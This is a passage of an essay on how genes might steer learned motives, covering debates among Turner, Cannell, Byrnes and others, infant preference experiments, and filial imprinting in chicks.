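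It is less clear how unpredictable a concept's location in the brain must be. Turner rejects the idea that each concept forms in roughly the same place in everyone, where genes could attach a reward to it. He argues that the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone. But Ratan Murty and colleagues found that touching faces activates the usual face area in people blind from birth. Genes might therefore connect the whole area to a reward circuit without picking out individual neurons. Faces are a favourable case, though, because everyone encounters them early and often. Byrnes thinks the idea of death may form in the same part of the temporal lobe in most people, perhaps even to the millimetre, but doubts that it involves the same neurons. Genes could hardly use a patch of cortex to detect thoughts of death if that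 patch also handled many other ideas.

Turner presents three possibilities, at least one of which must be true:

1. The problem of locating learned concepts is solvable, evolution solved it, and AI developers could do the same.
2. Evolution solved it in a way that AI developers cannot copy.
3. Genes cannot refer directly to most of the thoughts and concepts that interest us.

He favours the third. He first thought there was less than a 4% chance that evolution had found a way around the problem. He raised this to about 8% after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's criticism of Lorenz. Lorenz had called a chick's pecking innate, but research on embryos traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. That criticism is a weak reason to lower the estimate, because it concerns how a movement develops rather than whether a circuit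 can refer to a concept.

### A crude detector can train a better one

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks evolution did solve the problem. In his account, genes specify a simple detector for a proxy cue. At a certain stage of development, the detector's signal selects the learned circuit that best matches it, and that circuit takes over. For example, a newly hatched chick needs only a circuit that responds to something large, nearby and moving, which will nearly always be a parent. The chick no longer needs this crude circuit by the time it can recognise its own mother.

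A learned detector can become more accurate than the crude detector that trains it. Suppose the crude detector mislabels one picture in ten at random. Over thousands of pictures, most cat-shaped things will still be labeled "cat", and the random mistakes will largely cancel out. But if the crude detector labels every fox as a cat, the learned detector will copy the mistake. Cannell suggests that the cortex's general knowledge of how things look provides some protection, since a learned detector could reject objects that are very unlike those it met during training.

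Byrnes has proposed that the superior colliculus could contain the crude detector and that the amygdala could learn from its signal. He expects the two parts to be in different places because they need different kinds of input. The learner can use inputs whose meaning varies from animal to animal, because it learns from experience which ones are useful. The crude detector has nothing to correct it, so it needs inputs whose meaning is consistent across animals.

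Cannell extends the idea from chicks to human attraction and jealousy. Innate circuits might first direct attraction toward the general human form and then refine it with further cues, such as body shape. Jealousy might need two stages. Attraction would first fix attention on one person, and cues such as gaze, smiles, laughter and touch would then indicate that this person was interested in somebody else. Cannell points to the mistakes such a system would make, including chicks that follow humans, people who find pictures arousing, and anger at inanimate objects. These mistakes fit his account but are not strong evidence for it, because a person who has learned entirely from reward might also react to a picture that resembles the real thing.

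Turner replied that the chick's case does not involve an inaccessible concept, because the senses detect movement and size directly. He asked what cue could signal being cheated, and whether it could be reliable enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats. Pope, who had helped Turner develop the argument, agreed that genes can guide learning through sensory cues. Turner and Pope therefore disagree with Cannell less than the title of Turner's essay suggests. All three accept that a cue can lead to a learned motive, but they disagree about how far that motive can extend beyond the cue.

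In Cannell's proposal, the cue labels a learned concept, which other innate circuits can then use. The cue might instead just deliver a reward, so that the animal learns to approach whatever came before the reward. Either mechanism would make a chick follow its mother, and a brain might use both.

### Bodily signals, stored examples and finished organs

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that Turner's argument starts too late in evolution. Animals were regulating their bodies, finding food and avoiding danger long before any had a cortex. When the cortex evolved, it received signals from these older systems through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. Kulveit thinks that the cortex learns to predict these signals, and that its concepts are therefore connected from the start to what matters for survival. For example, a person who imagines being threatened with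 a weapon may feel their heart beat faster. Genes would not have to locate the concept of an armed attacker, because the cortex would have learned it partly by predicting fear.

Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked "Do we… know this?" and wanted evidence that genes have meaningful access to abstract concepts. He also didn't see how bodily signals would make it easier to specify love for one's family. The example of the imagined attacker shows that a thought can set off an innate reaction, but ordinary learning could have linked the two. The rats that suddenly wanted salt are better evidence for Kulveit's view, since a new bodily state changed how they responded to a lever they had learned about earlier. But taste signals reach the brainstem directly, so the experiment doesn't show whether an innate circuit could respond in the same way to an idea such as debt or betrayal.

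Another critic suggested that genes could identify a concept by examples. Genes might store something like a few highly compressed pictures of trees and, once the brain had developed, connect a circuit to whichever neurons responded most strongly to those pictures, wherever the neurons were. They might likewise identify death as whatever follows severe illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to act. The examples would only need to pick out roughly the right concept, so the method could still work for people who also believed in ghosts.

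Turner thought such a mechanism was possible in theory but unlikely to work, because illness and unconsciousness are learned concepts too. Defenders of his argument added that children often have to be told that death is permanent and bad, whereas they would expect a built-in fear to appear as soon as a child understood what death was. They also pointed out that a person can fear death without any special circuit, since death would prevent nearly everything else the person wants. The critic conceded that fear of death might arise this way, but still thought genes could specify other quite abstract motives. Neither side had an experiment that could settle the matter, and nobody has found a brain mechanism that stores examples and searches for a match.

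The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller considers the problem misconceived. Genes don't need access to a finished spine or heart to build one. Genetic variants that build slightly better organs spread. He thinks selection could produce a fear of death in the same way, and that Turner has mistaken a failure of imagination for a limit on evolution. Jumping spiders have extra eyes that detect predators approaching from behind, and Miller counts these eyes as a kind of built-in fear of death. He also cites twin studies as evidence that genes influence abstract values.

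Turner and Pope replied that they accept that selection can make animals avoid death, but want to know what it changes in the brain to do so. Turner imagines frogs that learn as adults to recognise a dangerous current. If the current has no distinctive sight, sound or smell, selection may be unable to attach an innate fear to it, even though the frogs know about it. Biologists looking at the dangers that frogs do avoid might never notice that this fear is missing.

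Miller is right that genes can produce a complex result by a route nobody can describe, but his comparison with organs misses Turner's main point. Genes control where a heart forms and help determine what its cells do, whereas the role of a neuron in the cortex depends on the person's experience. A motive that refers to a learned concept therefore needs some process during life that connects it to that concept. Such motives could still be numerous and powerful.

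### From tickling to jokes

Byrnes proposes that circuits called Thought Assessors carry out that process. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem and learns to predict one innate reaction that the Steering Subsystem is about to produce. Inputs that improve the prediction grow stronger, and the rest fade. One assessor might predict goosebumps, another crying, and another how rewarding a thought will be overall. According to Marblestone's account in Asterisk, Byrnes expects to find hundreds or thousands of them, mainly in the striatum and nearby regions.

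Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. Many biologists think it evolved as a signal of play, which lets young animals practise fighting and fleeing without mistaking each other's intentions. Byrnes proposes that an innate circuit produces laughter when it detects slight signs of danger but everything else suggests safety. A parent's tickling meets both conditions for a baby.

A simple learning rule shows how an assessor could extend this reaction. Suppose it predicts by adding up the strengths of its active inputs, then changes each of those strengths by the learning rate times the error, which is the actual outcome minus the prediction. A baby sees wiggling fingers and the nursery wallpaper, and a tickle makes it laugh. Laughter counts as 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and both inputs start at 0. The error is 1, so both rise to 0.5. Later the baby sees only the wallpaper and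 doesn't laugh. The assessor predicted 0.5, so the error is −0.5 and the wallpaper's strength falls to 0.25. If the two situations keep alternating, the fingers' strength approaches 1 and the wallpaper's approaches 0.

The baby may now start to laugh before the fingers touch it, because the Steering Subsystem can act on the assessor's prediction. Byrnes thinks the subsystem sometimes accepts the prediction and sometimes overrides it using its own information, which also corrects the assessor. Without these corrections, a false prediction of laughter could cause laughter and so appear true.

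As the child grows, the cortex learns more abstract patterns, which the same assessor can then use. Peekaboo combines a brief disappearance with a familiar face. Teasing has the form of an attack but comes from a friend. A joke may set up a threat or a confusion that turns out to be harmless. Genes need to supply only the original reaction and a learner with access to enough of the cortex, without specifying what a joke is or which neurons will represent one.

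The first part of this account has experimental support. In 2023, Natalie Gloveli, Michael Brecht and colleagues reported that cells in part of the periaqueductal grey, in the brainstem, responded when rats played or researchers tickled them. Suppressing activity there made the rats less playful and less ticklish. This is evidence of an innate play circuit below the cortex, but it does not show that the circuit combines signs of danger and safety in the way Byrnes suggests.

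There is also good evidence that animals learn to predict innate reactions. A rat freezes when it hears a tone that warns of an electric shock, though it had no reason to fear the tone before the experiment. Signals about the tone and the shock meet in the amygdala, where the connections that carry the tone signal become stronger. The amygdala can then make the rat freeze through the periaqueductal grey. An assessor for fear would work in much this way. Brains can also train different circuits with different signals, as fruit fly brains do.

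Learning can also build one concept on another, at least in a computer. In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman created a model that started with a simple cue, one object setting another in motion, and used it to learn what hands look like. Since people usually look at what their hands are doing, the model could then use hands to learn to detect the direction of a person's gaze. The model shows that a few simple cues can lead to a fairly abstract concept, but it doesn't show that infants learn it this way.

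The step from peekaboo to jokes is still conjecture. No experiment has followed one predictor in a brain from a simple trigger to an abstract one. Marblestone, who finds the theory promising, says its details are far from validated and testing it may require large brain-mapping projects.

### Compassion, spite and the wish for approval

Social motives are harder to explain than laughter because they depend on what another person thinks or feels. An insult, for example, may be a quiet remark that affects only people who understand it. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes aimed only to suggest what kinds of algorithm might solve this problem. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (last revised May 2026) presents his more detailed hypothesis.

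Under this hypothesis, rough visual detectors in the superior colliculus respond to features such as faces. When one does, the brainstem can direct attention to the person and change how fast other circuits learn at that moment. The amygdala learns to predict these responses, so it can later signal that a person is involved even when someone is only thinking about an absent friend.

The brain also needs some information about the friend's feelings. Byrnes suggests that it comes from briefly having a faint version of the same feeling oneself. The learned idea of pain is partly the same for one's own pain and another person's, so thinking about a friend's injury weakly activates predictors that learned from one's own injuries. If the brain is also signalling at that moment that another person is involved, an innate circuit can treat this activation as information about that person.

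Byrnes calls this the compassion/spite circuit, because its effect depends on whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy. In *Social drives 1*, he divides its output into four kinds of reward. Sympathy Reward makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant. Approval Reward depends on how a friend feels about oneself, so admiration is pleasant and contempt is painful. Schadenfreude Reward makes an enemy's suffering pleasant, and Provocation Reward makes it satisfying to upset an enemy.

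Approval Reward could explain Marblestone's shame in front of the scientist he admires. It could also spread tastes. If Carol admires Doris and Doris likes baggy jeans, Carol may start to enjoy wearing them because she can imagine Doris approving. Approval Reward is also a possible answer to Sutskever's puzzle about social standing, since the brain would only need a way to tell when somebody who matters to us thinks well or badly of us, rather than a sensor for social standing itself.

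The hypothesis is a sketch, and some parts have more support than others. Experiments have established that the superior colliculus responds to visual threats and that the amygdala learns. Mice also have hypothalamic circuits for company. But nobody has identified the compassion/spite circuit in any animal, and its division into four rewards comes from thinking about everyday behaviour. The contrast between friends and enemies may also be too simple. In a Red Cross survey in Afghanistan, 65% of people said they would save a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them, and 31% said they would not. People might not do what they tell an interviewer they would, but the answers suggest that they can still feel sympathy for an enemy.

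Approval might instead be a learned reward. Byrnes argues that it must be innate because people enjoy admiration without thinking about what they will gain from it later. But people and animals may also enjoy some learned rewards without thinking about later gains, such as the signal that kept its value for Holland and Rescorla's rats after the food had lost its appeal. A child could likewise come to enjoy approval for itself. It would support Byrnes's view if researchers found cells in the hypothalamus or brainstem that responded to approval and produced reward even in young animals for which approval had never led to anything else.

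## What do newborns and infants prefer before they have had much chance to learn?

Newborns have had almost no time to learn what other people's goodwill leads to, so if social contact already rewards them, the reward is probably not learned. Newborns cannot say what they want and control few of their movements, so researchers infer their preferences from where they look, how they suck and what faces they make, and a few months later from what they reach for.

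Looking is the most common measure of infants' preferences. A researcher shows an infant two pictures side by side, or moves one slowly past its eyes, and records how long the infant looks or how far it turns its head. If infants consistently look longer at one picture, they can tell the two apart and that picture holds their attention better. But they may not like it better, since people also stare at things that frighten or puzzle them. Psychologists sometimes interpret long looks in two ways within one experiment. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) counted a longer look as a sign of surprise when a puppet changed its behaviour, and as a sign of preference when two puppets later appeared together.

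Sucking can give better evidence of wanting, because an experimenter can make a sound depend on how a baby sucks. If babies suck differently when doing so plays a particular voice, the voice is acting as a reward. Reaching, which infants can do from about five months, looks more like an adult's choice. But each infant usually reaches only once, and an infant with no preference may still grab something. Facial expressions show how a baby reacts to something it already has, not whether it would seek it out. Rats with only a brainstem still make facial expressions in response to tastes, but they don't seek out food.

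In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes asks whether a finding about newborns replicates, whether the baby could have learned the behaviour, and which part of the brain produces it. The last question matters mainly for his view that the cortex learns from scratch, so the first two matter more for working out which motives are innate.

### Sweet, bitter and the mother's voice

The evidence on taste is strong for all three questions. In 1988, Diana Rosenstein and Harriet Oster filmed 12 babies about two hours old, before their first feed, as they tasted different solutions. Sugar made them relax and suck. They gaped at bitter quinine and pursed their lips at a sour solution, but had no distinctive expression for salt. Other researchers have found that babies in their first days drink more sugar water than plain water, and drink even more if it is sweeter. The evidence that newborns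 avoid drinking bitter liquids is weaker. In a 1992 study, adding bitter urea did not make newborns drink less, but it did make babies older than two weeks drink less.

Sweetness may be familiar at birth, because fetuses swallow the fluid around them, which contains some sugar. But babies also gape at bitter quinine, which familiarity can't explain, and they make a different face for sour, so novelty alone would not explain the faces they make. The brainstem seems to be enough for these reactions, because in the 1970s Jacob Steiner saw much the same expressions in babies with anencephaly, a condition in which most of the forebrain never develops.

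Newborns also prefer their mother's voice, but this preference has a different origin. In 1980, Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer tested ten babies less than three days old. Each baby wore headphones and sucked on a teat that gave no milk. Babies suck in bursts with pauses between them. For half of the babies, a pause longer than their own average turned on a recording of their mother reading a children's story, and a shorter pause turned on another woman reading it. For the rest, the rule was the opposite. Eight of the ten shifted their pauses in the direction that produced their mother's voice. When the researchers reversed the rule for four of the babies, all four adjusted their pauses accordingly.

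These babies had spent only a few hours with their mothers since birth, but they had been hearing their mothers' voices in the womb for weeks. Later experiments suggest that this earlier experience shaped their preference. Newborns did not prefer their father's voice to another man's, although they could tell the two apart. In 1986, DeCasper and Melanie Spence reported on babies whose mothers had read one story aloud twice a day for the last six weeks of pregnancy. The newborns preferred that story to an unfamiliar one, even when a different woman read it.

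Genes may have supplied only a tendency to find familiar voices rewarding, or perhaps familiar sounds in general. So within three days of birth, a baby can already have learned to value something enough to work for it.

Learning probably also strengthens the preference for baby talk, the high, sing-song speech that adults use with infants. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that repeats infant experiments on a large scale, tested this preference in 2,329 infants between three and 15 months old. The infants listened longer to baby talk than to ordinary adult speech, and the difference was larger in older infants. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026), a review of the network's first decade, concludes that some findings about infants replicate well and others don't.

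### Faces and moving bodies

In 1975, Carolyn Goren and colleagues moved a simple drawing of a face past 40 newborns whose median age was nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow it than to follow a face with scrambled features or a blank outline. Many psychologists doubted the result until Mark Johnson and colleagues repeated it in 1991 with babies in their first hour of life at two maternity hospitals.

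A nine-minute-old baby has had little chance to learn about faces by seeing them. Some researchers have looked for a preference for faces before birth, by shining three dots of light through the mother's abdomen. Fetuses in the last third of pregnancy reportedly turned towards dots arranged like two eyes and a mouth more than towards the same dots upside down. But a follow-up did not find this difference, according to *The domestic chick as an animal model of autism spectrum disorder*, so the claim about fetuses is much less secure than the one about newborns.

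It is less clear that the newborns were responding to a face as such. In 2004, Viola Macchi Cassia and colleagues showed newborns photographs of faces, some with the features rearranged. The babies preferred an upright face to an inverted one. But they also preferred a scrambled face with most features in the upper half to one with most in the lower half, and had no preference between the top-heavy scrambled face and a real one. A general preference for top-heavy patterns would explain all three results. In another experiment, newborns preferred an upright face-like pattern when its spots were dark on a light background, but not when the contrast was reversed. That result fits a detector for eyes and mouths somewhat better, though it could also come from a second simple bias.

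*Face detection mechanisms*, a review of the debate, recommends testing any proposed face detector with an inverted face and an asymmetrical arrangement of the same features, to distinguish a response to faces from one to symmetry or top-heaviness. It also mentions that newly hatched chicks and tortoises prefer face-like patterns. Whatever triggers the preference in humans, it changes quickly. By three months, infants still prefer faces but no longer prefer top-heavy shapes, according to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*.

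Newborns may also prefer to look at things that move like animals. In 2008, Francesca Simion and colleagues showed two-day-old babies films in which a few dots of light marked the joints of a walking hen. The babies looked longer at the hen than at dots moving randomly, and longer at an upright hen than an upside-down one. They had never seen a hen, so they cannot have learned how one walks.

But a 2014 study by Christel Bidet-Ildei and colleagues complicates this. Three-day-olds preferred dots showing a person walking on the spot to random dots, but the preference disappeared when both sets of dots also travelled across the screen. The babies also preferred any travelling pattern to the same pattern staying in place. Movement across the field of view therefore seems to attract newborns at least as strongly as lifelike movement does.

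### Which part of the brain turns the head?

John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed in 1991 that babies process faces with two mechanisms. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes the first, Conspec, as an innate detector below the cortex that directs newborns' attention to faces. The second, Conlearn, is a system in the cortex that then learns to recognise individuals from what the baby sees. In 1998, Simion and colleagues tested newborns with one eye covered and found that they preferred face-like patterns only on the side of the visual field that sends stronger signals to the superior colliculus, a structure below the cortex. This is indirect evidence for a detector below the cortex.

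In *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, Blumberg and Adolph (2023) give a more general reason to think that newborn head and eye movements come from the brainstem. In kittens under 60 days old, electrically stimulating the motor cortex produced movement at only 5% of the sites tested, compared with about 67% by 12 weeks. Stimulating the superior colliculus moved the eyes, neck and limbs of kittens just two days old. A stroke in the cortex often paralyses adults, but babies who have a similar stroke around birth show no movement problem at first, and their disability usually appears after six months or more. Because mammals' brains develop in much the same order, Blumberg and Adolph estimate that human motor cortex begins to control movement at three to six months.

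They conclude that psychologists who credit newborns with knowledge, morals or goals must accept either that these come from brain areas below the cortex, and so are not early forms of the adult versions, or that newborns' movements do not reliably reveal them.

Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, think instead that the cortex has a weak influence on eye movements from the beginning, and that this influence gradually strengthens. The evidence from strokes cannot rule this out. It shows that babies can move without part of the cortex, but a healthy cortex could still affect where they look.

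Brain recordings have not settled where the face preference comes from either. In 2019, Marco Buiatti and colleagues found that face-like patterns produced a stronger electrical response than inverted ones in babies one to four days old, and they traced this response to the cortex. *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* treats this as evidence of a cortical route that works alongside a faster one below the cortex. But the cortex might respond to a face without making the head turn towards it. In rat pups, cells in the motor cortex fire after a movement because they are sensing it rather than causing it.

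*A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection* argues that the monkey superior colliculus contains a face template. But Gongchen Yu, Richard Krauzlis and colleagues reported in 2024 that cells in the colliculus of adult monkeys lost their preference for faces when the researchers temporarily blocked signals to the visual cortex. The adult colliculus apparently gets its information about faces from the cortex. A newborn's colliculus might still have its own crude detector, but nobody has recorded from one. A detector below the cortex remains the more likely explanation for newborns' preference for faces, and the preference would be innate in either case.

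### Do newborns copy faces?

In 1977, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that newborns imitate adults' gestures. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes one of their experiments, in which an adult looked blankly at a baby 12 to 17 days old for 90 seconds, made one gesture four times in 15 seconds, such as sticking out the tongue, and then waited 20 seconds for a response. Judges watched films of the babies without knowing which gesture the adult had made, and they guessed what each baby was copying better than chance. If newborns do imitate adults, they would need some innate way to match the face they see to movements of their own face, which they can't see. They might also have an innate inclination to copy other people, which would let culture influence what children do and want from early on.

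*Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues, 2016) used many more comparisons. The researchers tested 106 infants at one, three, six and nine weeks. At each age, an adult made nine gestures and sounds for the infants, who also watched a spoon poke through a tube and a box open. The researchers checked whether infants made each gesture more often in response to that gesture than to each of the other ten displays.

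They found no gesture that met this standard. Infants stuck out their tongues at a protruding tongue more often than at seven of the other displays, but not more often than at an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face. If the open mouth had been the only comparison, as is usual, the one-week-olds would have appeared to imitate. Testing nine gestures at four ages gave 36 possible cases of imitation. In 14 of them, infants made the gesture more often in response to the matching display than to at least one other display, but they never made it more often than in response to all the others.

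Meltzoff, Murray and 11 other researchers replied in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)* (2018), which lists 11 flaws in the experiment. Newborns cannot produce some of the sounds they were tested on, such as "ee". Eleven displays in 11 minutes may have exhausted them, some were drowsy, and only 25 of the 106 completed every test. The adult demonstrated each gesture for 30 seconds at most. An earlier review had found imitation in every study that used at least 60 seconds, but in only 31% of those that used 40 or less. Meltzoff and colleagues reanalysed the data and found imitation of tongue protrusion at all four ages. The original team later called this analysis "statistically liberal" and post hoc in *Individual differences in neonatal “imitation” fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020).

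Some of these criticisms are fair, especially the one about sounds that babies can't make. But they don't explain why infants stuck out their tongues about as often when they saw a happy or sad face as when they saw someone stick out a tongue. If an interesting face makes babies stick out their tongues, as bursts of music do, they need not be copying it. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* points out that most studies that found no imitation tested babies more than a week old, but Meltzoff and Moore's original experiment also tested babies more than a week old.

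In *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, Davis, Redshaw and colleagues combined 336 results from 33 groups of newborns. The average effect was fairly large, at 0.68 standard deviations, but results varied greatly between studies. Earlier reviews had proposed 13 differences in method that might explain the variation, but none did. The variation was, however, associated with the institution where the researchers worked. Some laboratories may do something important that nobody has written down, or newborn imitation may not exist and researchers who expect it may be making choices that make it appear. Several members of this team had also worked on the 2016 study, so they are not neutral, but the pattern is still a poor basis for treating newborn imitation as established.

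### Helpers and hinderers

A preference for kind individuals would be much closer to an adult value. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported one in 2007. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. A second shape (the helper) pushed it up, and a third (the hinderer) pushed it back down. When an experimenter offered the infants the helper and the hinderer, all 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants also chose a helper over a neutral shape, and a neutral shape over a hinderer.

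Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed in 2012 that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, which it reached only with help. In their version, infants chose whichever shape they had seen with the bouncing, even if that was the hinderer, and showed no preference if the climber bounced in both cases. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes had not pointed up the hill in Scarf's version, so infants may not have understood what it was trying to do. In 2015 she reported that if the climber looked uphill, infants preferred the helper even when the climber didn't bounce.

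Other laboratories had less success finding a preference for helpers, even with Hamlin's advice. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two repetitions of an experiment in which one puppet helps another open a box and a third slams it shut. In the original, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. In the repetitions, 62.5% and 50% did, and neither result differed reliably from chance. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) reports that 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper in the hill scenario.

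Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, including Hamlin, report the largest test, a ManyBabies project, in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 infants and analysed data from 567 of them, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. Among infants who saw a climber helped or hindered, 49.34% chose the helper. Among those who saw the same pushing done to a lifeless object, 55.85% chose the shape that pushed it up. Neither figure differed from chance. The helping condition had roughly 300 infants, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so a preference anywhere near as strong as the one reported in 2007 is very unlikely in this version of the experiment.

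Woo and colleagues suggest several reasons why the preference might still exist. The hill scene may be a poor test of it, since a meta-analysis found larger effects when one puppet dropped a ball and another returned it or ran off with it. Infants tested by reaching also make only one choice, in front of a stranger, and the ManyBabies infants may have been unusually wary of strangers because they were tested soon after the Covid lockdowns. Woo and colleagues therefore showed the ball scene to 24 eleven-month-olds over video calls and measured how long they looked at each puppet. The infants looked at the helper for 10.1 seconds on average and at the hinderer for 6.6 seconds, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper.

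This is a strong result from a small sample, and researchers unconnected to Hamlin need to repeat it. The result also became much weaker when the puppets were less consistent. When one puppet acted out of character on the last of its five turns, 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful puppet. When the exception came on the first turn, 35 of 69 did, almost exactly half. Adults would easily prefer someone who helped four times out of five to someone who never helped.

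Even a reliable preference at 11 months could be learned. By then, adults have returned many dropped toys, and an infant may like whatever it has seen lead to a good outcome. Younger infants would provide better evidence, and Hamlin and Wynn reported in 2011 that three-month-olds look longer at the puppet that returns the ball. But three-month-olds also have some experience of help, and looking longer at that age may show only that the puppet caught their attention.

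### Cues that lead to values

The preferences most likely to be unlearned have very simple triggers, such as sugar on the tongue or dark spots near the top of an oval. These triggers resemble the proxy cues that genes could use to direct learning. A newborn can follow three dots arranged like a face without having any idea of a person or wanting company. But a baby that keeps turning towards faces will spend much of its waking life looking at the people who feed and comfort it, and can learn to want those particular people. The response to sweetness is closer to a complete innate drive, since newborns will drink more to get a sweet taste.

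Some innate social behaviour may appear only some time after birth, as sexual desire does. Babies begin to smile at people at about six to eight weeks. Babies born blind, who cannot have copied the smile from anyone's face, begin at around the same age, in response to voices and touch. Experiments on newborns therefore give only a minimum estimate of what genes supply.

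## How do genes control what is learned in early life?

A baby takes months to become attached to particular people, but a chick or duckling does something similar in a day or two. Soon after hatching, it follows a conspicuous moving object, usually its mother, learns to recognize it, and then prefers it to other things. Biologists call this filial imprinting. Douglas Spalding described it in chicks in the 1870s, and Konrad Lorenz made it famous in the 1930s with goslings that followed him. Researchers can hatch chicks in the dark and control everything they see, so they can separate innate preferences from learned ones more cleanly than in babies.

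### What a chick likes before it has seen anything

*Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) describes two systems: an unlearned attraction to certain features and a learned memory of a particular object. Chicks that have never seen another animal are drawn to a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic chicken. Its head and neck attract them most. They also approach a stuffed duck and even a stuffed polecat, a predator.

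Chicks need some experience to develop this attraction. Those that sit quietly in a dark incubator don't develop it, but a little handling and some time in a running wheel are enough. A chick couldn't learn what a hen looks like from either, so the experience triggers the preference without supplying its content.

Giorgio Vallortigara's group in Italy has found other preferences in chicks with no visual experience. In 2005 the group tested newly hatched chicks with moving dots of light like those Simion and colleagues later showed to babies. The chicks approached a walking hen made of dots more than dots moving randomly, but they were just as drawn to a walking cat as to the hen. In 2010 the group reported that chicks preferred an object that had started moving by itself to one that moved only after something hit it. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* adds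 two more preferences, for face-like patterns and for the colour red, which is prominent on a hen's head.

These features are proxy cues of the kind Cannell described. They direct the chick towards an object worth learning about, although none of them identifies a hen, let alone a particular hen.

Gabriel Horn and his colleagues at Cambridge, including McCabe, studied the learned part. They trained chicks with a rotating red box or a rotating blue cylinder, both lit from inside, and later let them choose between the two. Fifteen minutes of training gave chicks a preference that lasted at least two days. An hour of training made the preference more durable but not stronger. Seeing the other object the next day affected these chicks less.

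The memory depends on a small region of the forebrain called the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM). Chicks did not imprint if researchers removed the IMM from both sides of the brain before training. Damaging the IMM less than three hours after training also disrupted the memory, according to *Mapping the Neural Substrates of Recent and Remote Visual Imprinting Memory*. A second store, which nobody has located, starts to work a few hours after training and by the next day can support the memory without the IMM.

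Removing the IMM did not abolish the attraction to the stuffed fowl, and a drug that impairs imprinting leaves it intact, so the two systems are at least partly separate. In another experiment, researchers stimulated the IMM for five hours with either 1.5 or 4.5 electrical pulses a second. The chicks later approached a light that flashed at the rate they had received. Stimulating two visual areas did not have this effect. The experiment is unusually direct evidence that the IMM stores what a chick has learned, because the researchers seem to have created a preference without showing the chick anything.

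Genes also influence how the chick gathers information. After a short exposure to an object, a chick temporarily prefers something slightly different. It may therefore look at its mother from new angles instead of learning only her left side. Chicks that see two views of a model hen in quick alternation later find it harder to tell the views apart, probably because they have learned to treat them as one object. With more exposure, the chick comes to strongly prefer what is familiar.

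### A hormone that opens the window

A critical period is a stage of development in which a certain kind of experience has a lasting effect that it does not have later. The best-known example comes from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on kittens in the 1960s. When they kept one of a kitten's eyes closed during its first few months, most cells in the visual cortex stopped responding to that eye, and the kitten could hardly see with it afterwards. Closing an adult cat's eye for much longer had no such effect.

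In chicks, the critical period for imprinting lasts from about the first to the third day after hatching. Many researchers now call it a sensitive period because its limits can move. *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3* explains that the period can last a few days longer if a chick meets nothing suitable to imprint on. Learning about one object therefore helps to end the period in which the chick can easily learn about another.

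In 2012 Shinji Yamaguchi and colleagues found that a thyroid hormone called T3 starts the period when chicks can imprint. T3 in a chick's brain peaks around hatching, and imprinting training raises it further because blood vessels in the brain convert more of an inactive form of the hormone into T3. Drugs that blocked this conversion impaired imprinting. Four-day-old chicks that had grown up in the dark could no longer imprint, but an injection of T3 restored this ability. *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* reports that the injection takes about 30 minutes to work. Caffeine did not have the same effect, so T3 was probably doing more than making the chicks alert.

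By the eighth day, injecting T3 just before training no longer worked. But chicks that had received T3 on the first or fourth day could still imprint on the eighth. Something other than a shortage of T3 must therefore help to close the window. *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* suggests that stress hormones and the growth of insulation around nerve fibres may also play a part.

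T3 also affects the unlearned preferences. Miura, Aoki and colleagues (2018), in *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference*, trained chicks with a rotating red toy and then tested them with animated dots. The training brought out a preference for dots that moved like a walking chick, although the toy did not move that way. T3 made chicks more likely to develop this preference. Thyroid hormones may also time learning in mammals. *Thyroid hormones act as a timer for the postnatal maturation* concludes that they help set the limits of a critical period in the cortex.

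A hormone that peaks at hatching causes a chick to learn at the time when the nearest large animal is most likely to be its mother. Genes can therefore lead the chick to learn who its mother is without encoding what she looks like. But their effect also depends on earlier experience. According to *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, ducklings can come to prefer their own species' maternal call only if they have heard the calls that ducklings make inside the egg. A biologist who hatched a duckling in isolation could easily overlook such an experience, as Lehrman warned.

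### When the first moving object is not the mother

A chick that sees only a rotating red box will follow the box, though McCabe reports that this preference weakens if the chick then lives with other chicks. But in many bird species, early exposure to the wrong animal also affects sexual attraction in adulthood. Tex, a female whooping crane hatched in 1967 and raised by hand at a Texas zoo, showed little interest in male cranes but courted men. The biologist George Archibald spent several breeding seasons dancing with her to get her to lay eggs, and artificial insemination produced a chick in 1982. Some keepers who raise cranes for release now wear crane costumes and feed the chicks with puppets.

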